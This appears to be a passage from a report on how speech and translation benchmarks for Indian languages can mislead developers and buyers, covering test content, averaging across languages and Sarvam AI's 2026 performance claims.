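For *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026), from IIT Madras and Josh Talks, recorded unscripted phone conversations between pairs of people paid to talk about everyday topics. The benchmark has 536 hours of speech from 36,691 people in 15 languages, including Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi. The team grouped districts into 139 regional clusters and sampled each in proportion to its population. When calculating word error rate, they accept several spellings of the same word.

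Sarvam Audio had the lowest error rate in 13 languages. The table shows percentages for four of the 14 systems, including IndicConformer, AI4Bharat's open speech model.

| Language | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | IndicConformer | GPT-4o Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 33.9 |
| Urdu | 7.0 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 35.4 |
| Odia | 14.0 | 20.9 | 14.4 | 72.5 |
| Tamil | 14.2 | 15.7 | 19.9 | 64.2 |
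| Malayalam | 18.9 | 21.7 | 26.0 | 97.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 20.9 | 18.4 | 35.4 | 49.0 |
| Maithili | 24.8 | 25.6 | 24.7 | 60.4 |

Even the best system for Bhojpuri made three times as many errors in Bhojpuri as in Hindi, so Hindi scores are a poor guide to performance on Bhojpuri speech, just as they were for Bhojpuri translation. The Malayalam figures are harder to interpret because word error rate, like BLEU, gives worse scores to languages with many word endings.

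The transcripts may favour IndicConformer, which drafted those in Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili before people corrected them. It beat Gemini 3 Pro in those four languages and lost in the other eleven. Corrected drafts can retain a model's spellings, though the team may also have picked IndicConformer for these languages because it was already good at them.

Differences between groups of speakers were mostly small. Systems did slightly better on women's speech than on men's, and slightly worse on speakers aged 18 to 22 than on those over 46. Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu had error rates of 55% to 65%, but the benchmark has only 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers, so this group is probably very small. The team removed recordings with poor sound quality, so systems may make more errors on a call from a noisy market than these results suggest.

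#### Accents and schooling

*Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026) covers all 22 scheduled languages with field recordings of 5,099 people in 356 districts. IndicConformer comes first, and Gemini 3 Pro trails by a wide margin. The recordings follow the protocol of IndicVoices, an earlier project connected with IndicConformer, which may give that model an advantage. Some of the researchers work at Sarvam, whose systems were also tested.

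The district results suggest that an average for a whole language can hide large regional differences. In Kannada, IndicConformer's error rate was 55% in Koppal, 52% in Gadag and 48% in Dharwad, all in northern Karnataka, but 18% in Hassan and 23% in Chikkaballapur, in the south. Each district had only about ten speakers and six minutes of audio, so a single district's figure means little. The similarly high rates in the three northern districts are stronger evidence of a regional pattern, and northern accents are a likely cause.

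In *Vimarsha*, Gemini's error rate was 22% on read speech and nearly 39% on conversation, though part of the increase may come from the phone line used for the conversations. Its error rate was also over five points higher for people with no schooling than for graduates. The other leading systems had almost no such gap, so a buyer who expects many users without schooling should test for it.

A second part of *Vimarsha* uses internet videos, on which the best systems' error rates rose from 10–15% to 27–34%. The team selected clips that were noisy or on which three speech systems disagreed. As with IndQA's filtered questions, this selection means the scores don't measure how often systems fail on ordinary recordings.

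#### Spelling and English words

Relying on a single reference causes the same problem in speech tests as in translation tests. For *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026), 1,062 people from 102 districts described photos, many of them local, in Hindi. Three people transcribed each recording. Even after the team removed differences in punctuation and markup, the transcripts differed for 76% of the recordings. Accepting a word that matched any of the three transcripts lowered the average error rate of ten systems from 24.8% to 17.8%, without changing their ranking.

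All ten systems made more mistakes on English words within Hindi speech than on Hindi words. The error rate on English words was 2.6 points higher for Google's Chirp 3 and 15.6 points higher for Shrutam, an open Hindi model. The two were less than three points apart on purely Hindi words, so a developer who tested them only on formal Hindi could easily miss how much worse Shrutam does on English words.

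## How the choice of test changes a model's apparent quality

A developer who picks a model by its score on a common test may pick the wrong one for Indian users. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The test's content differs from what people in the region write, ask or need translated.
2. A model's quality depends on the content.
3. Some models, or some regions, lose more than others when the content changes.
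4. Scores on the test therefore misstate how good the models are relative to one another, or how well one model serves different regions.

Without the third premise, every score on a test could be wrong and the models could still be ranked correctly. In this invented example, an agency wants to translate farming notices but has scores only for news.

| | News | Notices, if both models lose the same | Notices, if B loses less |
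|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Model B | 57 | 47 | 54 |

Either way, the news score overstates A's quality on notices by 10 points. This error in score matters to someone deciding whether any model is good enough to use. Only the last column also has an error in rank, which leads the agency to choose the worse model. Errors of this kind matter to someone choosing between models.

### Evidence for the premises

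There is good evidence that test content differs from regional use. FLORES draws only on news, a travel guide and children's non-fiction, and most of NTREX comes from British and American news outlets. Gala and colleagues evidently thought that ordinary translation data missed much of daily life in India, so they commissioned about 140,000 extra training pairs containing things people say to payment apps, food-delivery apps and government services. The evidence is incomplete because nobody seems to have published a representative sample of what Indians translate or ask. For some uses the mismatch is probably small, since a physics question is much the same in Patna as in Paris.

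A model's score also depends on the test's content. Training on Jinghpaw stories made a model much better at translating stories but worse on FLORES+. On INCLUDE-2.0, models did worse on regional facts found mainly in local sources than on those documented in English, though the local questions may be harder. Cultivar mostly avoids this possible difference in difficulty, but its average effect was small and it changed little besides names.

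IN22 offers some of the best evidence that content affects some models' scores more than others', because the same team produced the reference translations for its written sentences and its conversations. Gala and colleagues compared IndicTrans2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on both. In Hindi, IndicTrans2 fell from 56.7 chrF++ on written text to 49.6 on conversations, while GPT-3.5 fell from 47.1 to 46.0, so IndicTrans2's lead shrank from 9.6 points to 3.6. Averaged over 13 languages, its lead shrank from 16.2 points to 12.8, although in Punjabi it grew. The researchers suggest that OpenAI had tuned GPT-3.5 for conversation. The conversations also have much shorter sentences, which could account for some of the change.

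Changing a test's content rarely lifts a weak model above a strong one, but it can reorder models of similar quality, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between. Rankings hardly moved in Cultivar, or when researchers replaced FLORES with BOUQuET, but both comparisons included models of very different quality. For Hindi sentences set in India, figures from Chen and colleagues imply that the original and rewritten tests ordered roughly 37 of the 496 possible pairs of models differently. Most of these pairs probably had similar scores.

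Chen and colleagues also found that in six of eight model families, larger models tended to do better on the rewritten sentences relative to the originals. They suggest that FLORES may understate how well stronger models translate. If so, a score could be too high or too low, and a developer can't correct it by subtracting a fixed number of points.

The evidence on differences between regions is weaker. Models translated Chinese sentences about the US better than those about China, but a hand count of errors showed no such gap for the three largest models.

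### Averages over different languages

An average can mislead readers even when the content is right. These are the average chrF++ scores that Gala and colleagues report for translation from English in 2023:

| | Microsoft | IndicTrans2 | IndicTrans2's lead on shared languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN22 written | 49.6 | 48.6 | 1.7 |
| FLORES-200 | 53.3 | 48.0 | 0.2 |

Microsoft seems to be ahead by one point on IN22 and by more than five on FLORES. But its IN22 average covers 15 languages, while IndicTrans2's covers 22. IndicTrans2 averaged 51.3 on the 15 shared languages and 42.7 on the other seven, which gives

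(15 × 51.3 + 7 × 42.7) / 22 = 48.6.

The other seven are Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Manipuri, Sanskrit, Santali and Sindhi. IndicTrans2 scored well in Dogri, but its scores in the other six were below its average for the shared languages. Supporting them lowered its overall average. Dropping Santali alone would have raised that average from 48.6 to 49.3, so a developer who wanted a higher average would have a reason to leave Santali speakers out.

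Comparing systems only on the languages they share makes their averages comparable but hides the languages that some of them lack. Microsoft's system, for example, did not support Dogri in 2023. An agency that has to publish in all 22 languages could count each unsupported language as zero, which would lower Microsoft's IN22 average to 33.8. That number mixes translation quality with coverage, so it is clearer to report the average for the shared languages alongside the number of languages each system supports.

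### IndicTrans2 and Google on FLORES and IN22

The choice between FLORES and IN22 also affects how IndicTrans2 compares with Google Translate. The table below gives new calculations from the chrF++ scores that Gala and colleagues published for systems from May 2023. It covers translation from English into the 15 languages for which both systems have scores on both tests in the same script.

| | FLORES-200 | IN22 written |
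|---|---|---|
| IndicTrans2's mean lead | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Mean lead without Maithili | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Mean lead, weighted by speakers | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| Languages in which Google led | 5 | 1 |

Google led in Hindi, Kannada, Marathi, Odia and Punjabi on FLORES, but only in Punjabi on IN22. Someone choosing a Hindi system would have preferred Google by 0.6 points on FLORES and IndicTrans2 by 2.1 points on IN22. Google is also slightly ahead on FLORES in the weighted row, where Hindi counts for almost half because languages are weighted by their first-language speakers in the 2011 census.

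#### Indian content

IN22's Indian content could explain the larger lead. If it does, IndicTrans2 should also do better against Google on other Indian texts. Two such tests come from the Workshop on Asian Translation (WAT), which used speeches and news from India's prime minister. Both systems have scores on all six tests below for seven languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu.

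| Test | Indian content | References from IndicTrans2's team | IndicTrans2's mean lead over Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | Little | No | 0.3 |
| NTREX | Little | No | 0.3 |
| WAT 2020 | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| IN22 conversations | Yes | Yes | 0.7 |
| IN22 written | Partly | Yes | 2.0 |
| WAT 2021 | Yes | No | 2.0 |

The lead is larger on all four tests with Indian content, which supports this explanation. But its size on those tests ranges from 0.6 to 2.0, and the results against Microsoft don't fit the explanation. On the languages both supported, IndicTrans2 led Microsoft by 0.2 points on FLORES and 1.4 on NTREX but trailed by 0.4 and 0.6 on the two WAT tests. The prime minister's speeches are also a common source of training data, so the WAT results may partly depend on which developer used more of them.

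#### Shared translators

IndicTrans2 may have done better on IN22 because its training translations came from the same pool of translators as the test's. If so, its lead over every competitor should be larger on IN22 than on the other test. The next table uses the 14 languages that all four systems supported on both tests.

| IndicTrans2's mean lead over | FLORES-200 | IN22 written |
|---|---|---|
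| Microsoft | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Google | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Largest *No Language Left Behind* model | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The lead over the *No Language Left Behind* model was the same on both tests. That model did unusually badly on the Nepali part of FLORES, and without Nepali the lead grows by about half a point from FLORES to the India-centric test. Shared translators could explain a change of that size, but probably not the two-point change against Google.

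Some of that change seems to come from Google's own results. In Odia, Google scored 13 points lower on IN22 than on FLORES, while the other three systems scored only about five points lower. The Odia references in FLORES may resemble Google's output. Google's BLEU score on them was 10.8 points higher than that of IndicTrans1, the predecessor of IndicTrans2. IN22's builders treated any gap above 10 points as a sign that a translator might have copied a system's output, although a better system can also produce such a gap.

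#### Chance

IndicTrans2's lead over Google was larger on IN22 in 12 of the 15 languages. If the lead were equally likely to grow or shrink in each language, at least 12 would change in the same direction only about 3.5% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this suggests because each test uses the same English sentences for every language, so an unusual choice of sentences could affect many languages at once. Odia and Sanskrit also account for over 40% of the total change in the lead.

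Human ratings suggest that IndicTrans2's lead on IN22 is real, whatever the reason it is larger than its lead on FLORES. The raters didn't see the references, so a system gained nothing by matching the translators' wording. They gave IndicTrans2 a higher average than Google in 14 of 15 languages, including Punjabi, where Google had the better chrF++ score. However, Gala and colleagues drew the raters from the pool of people who made IN22, who may have preferred a familiar style. The raters didn't rate FLORES sentences, so their ratings can't show whether the lead depends on Indian content.

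These results don't contradict Cultivar. Averaged over the 14 languages in the last table, the four systems rank in the same order on both tests: IndicTrans2, Microsoft, Google and the *No Language Left Behind* model. Microsoft and Google are almost tied on FLORES. The rankings do change within individual languages, and a buyer who needs only Hindi or Marathi would care more about those changes than the average.

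### Sarvam in 2026

In February 2026, Indian media reported that Sarvam, a Bengaluru company, had beaten the best-known American models. The Pioneer's headline was *India's Sarvam AI beats Google Gemini and ChatGPT*. The reports were mainly about Sarvam Vision, which reads documents, and a text-to-speech model. Sarvam also has a speech recogniser and a general language model, Sarvam 105B, and results for one product are weak evidence of how well the others perform.

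| Result | What the test used | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Vision: 84.3% | English documents | It reads English documents well |
| Sarvam 105B: won 90% of comparisons | 110 English prompts, translated | It answers general prompts in Indian languages well for its size |
| Sarvam 105B: 18 on a general index | Tests of general ability | It is weaker overall than several open models of similar size |
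| Sarvam Audio: lowest error rate in 13 of 15 languages | Phone conversations in India | It transcribes Indian speech well |

#### The document test

Sarvam's 84.3% is a score on olmOCR-Bench, which tests how accurately a system turns document images into text. IANS's *India's Sarvam AI outperforms global peers in OCR, speech models* opens by describing wins on benchmarks "for Indian languages", then quotes Sarvam co-founder Pratyush Kumar specifying that the score was for the "English only subset". Someone who read only the first sentence would wrongly conclude that the result was for Indian languages.

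Other outlets dropped the qualification. *India’s Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, on a site of India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), links the result to "complex Indian scripts". An accountant who handles Tamil invoices could easily take that as a recommendation. News Arena India's *Has Sarvam AI beaten ChatGPT and Google Gemini?* (2026) more carefully distinguished reading documents from general ability, but it too followed the score with a description of the model's training on Indian scripts and didn't mention that the test was in English.

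Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Vision* states that its OmniDocBench evaluation used 628 samples from an English-only portion of the test. It reports Indian-language results separately, on the Sarvam Indic OCR Bench. The Indic benchmark is the relevant one for Tamil invoices, but Sarvam built it and entered its own model, so a test by another team would be more convincing.

Scores on olmOCR-Bench also vary widely between kinds of English document. In the company's breakdown, no system scored above 50% on old scans, although several scored over 90% on tiny text. For an office with decades-old land records, the result for old scans would be more useful than the overall score of 84.3%.

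#### The language model

Sarvam AI's claims for its 105B model vary in scope. In the model card, the company claims state-of-the-art performance in 22 Indian languages "for its model size". In the launch post, it says the model outperforms significantly larger ones on Indian-language benchmarks. Its documentation gives the 90% win rate and describes extensive training on the ten most-spoken Indian languages.

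According to Build Fast with AI (2026), a technology blog, the test behind the 90% used 110 English prompts, which Sarvam translated into 22 languages. The prompts covered general chat, science and engineering, mathematics, and coding, in Indian scripts and Latin letters. This is a reasonable test of whether an Odia-speaking student can get help with algebra, but it measures little of what a model knows about crop insurance or the customs of Chhath.

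The independent tester behind Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) compared the model with open models of roughly the same size. (The scores aren't percentages.)

| Model | General index | Agentic index |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | Not given |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | Not given |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | 21 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 | 20 |
| Sarvam 105B | 18 | 25 |

Sarvam 105B came last on the general index but beat two of its four rivals on agentic tasks, which require a model to carry out several steps independently. Its results also varied among agentic tests. It scored only 1.5% on a hard test of work in a computer terminal, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. All four rivals use more computation per token because they activate more parameters.

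Artificial Analysis also found that the model tended to answer questions when it lacked the knowledge and should have declined. A farmer asking about a deadline could therefore get a wrong date. But these are general tests, so a score of 18 doesn't disprove Sarvam's claims about Indian languages. The 90% win rate doesn't show that the model is better overall than ChatGPT, either.

Sarvam 105B's ranking also varies between tests of Indian languages. It trailed Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, on IN22 but was far ahead of it on Indic Translation Bench. The speech result in the first table is the strongest evidence that Sarvam leads Google's models in Indian languages, because it comes from recordings of Indian speakers and covers many languages. But that result is for a different product, so a company buying a chatbot shouldn't rely on it.

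### Decisions based on scores

There is little public evidence that multilingual scores have determined purchases or government policy. The clearest examples of their influence are decisions by developers. Gala and colleagues had about 400 million English sentences to translate by machine into synthetic training text, and they gave each language a share proportional to its chrF++ score on the FLORES development set. Tamil got 22.6 million sentences and Santali 9.8 million.

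The rule makes some sense, because a model that translates badly into Santali will produce bad Santali training text. But a language with faulty FLORES references, and therefore lower scores, would get less data. An error in the test could then make the model itself worse in that language.

Developers also use scores to attract customers. Sarvam AI's documentation, which also gives prices, lists the 90% win rate among the key features. Gala and colleagues concluded from their results that IndicTrans2 was well suited to adoption across the Indian subcontinent. Neither case shows that a buyer chose the model because of its score.

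The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission has given Sarvam funding and computing power worth 246.72 crore rupees (about 2.5 billion rupees), according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. Sarvam trained its 105B model on computing power from this programme, so that model's scores can't have been the original reason for the support. Officials may have looked at results for earlier models, or may simply have wanted to support an Indian developer.

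Usage figures are also indirect evidence of a model's quality. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* reports that Sarvam-Translate has handled more than 100,000 requests, but users may have chosen it for its price, its range of languages or its handling of long documents.

### Reading a multilingual score

A few checks would have prevented most of the mistakes described above:

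1. Find out which languages and what kind of text the test used before looking at the percentage.
2. Compare averages only over languages that every system supports, and list the missing languages separately.
3. Look up the language that matters. Maithili alone accounted for most of IndicTrans2's average lead over Google on FLORES.
4. Make sure that the scores come from the same version of the test and the same formula. As the Norwegian corrections showed, new references alone can change a score a great deal.
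5. Treat a lead of a point or two as a tie unless a test from another team confirms it.
6. Check whether the people who built the test also built one of the models.

These checks help an agency choose between models but don't show whether the best one is good enough. To find out, the agency could take a random sample of 200 recent notices, translate them with the model and ask two fluent readers to mark serious errors. If 10 translations had such an error, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 9%. The agency might accept that error rate for sorting its incoming mail but not for telling farmers when to report crop damage.
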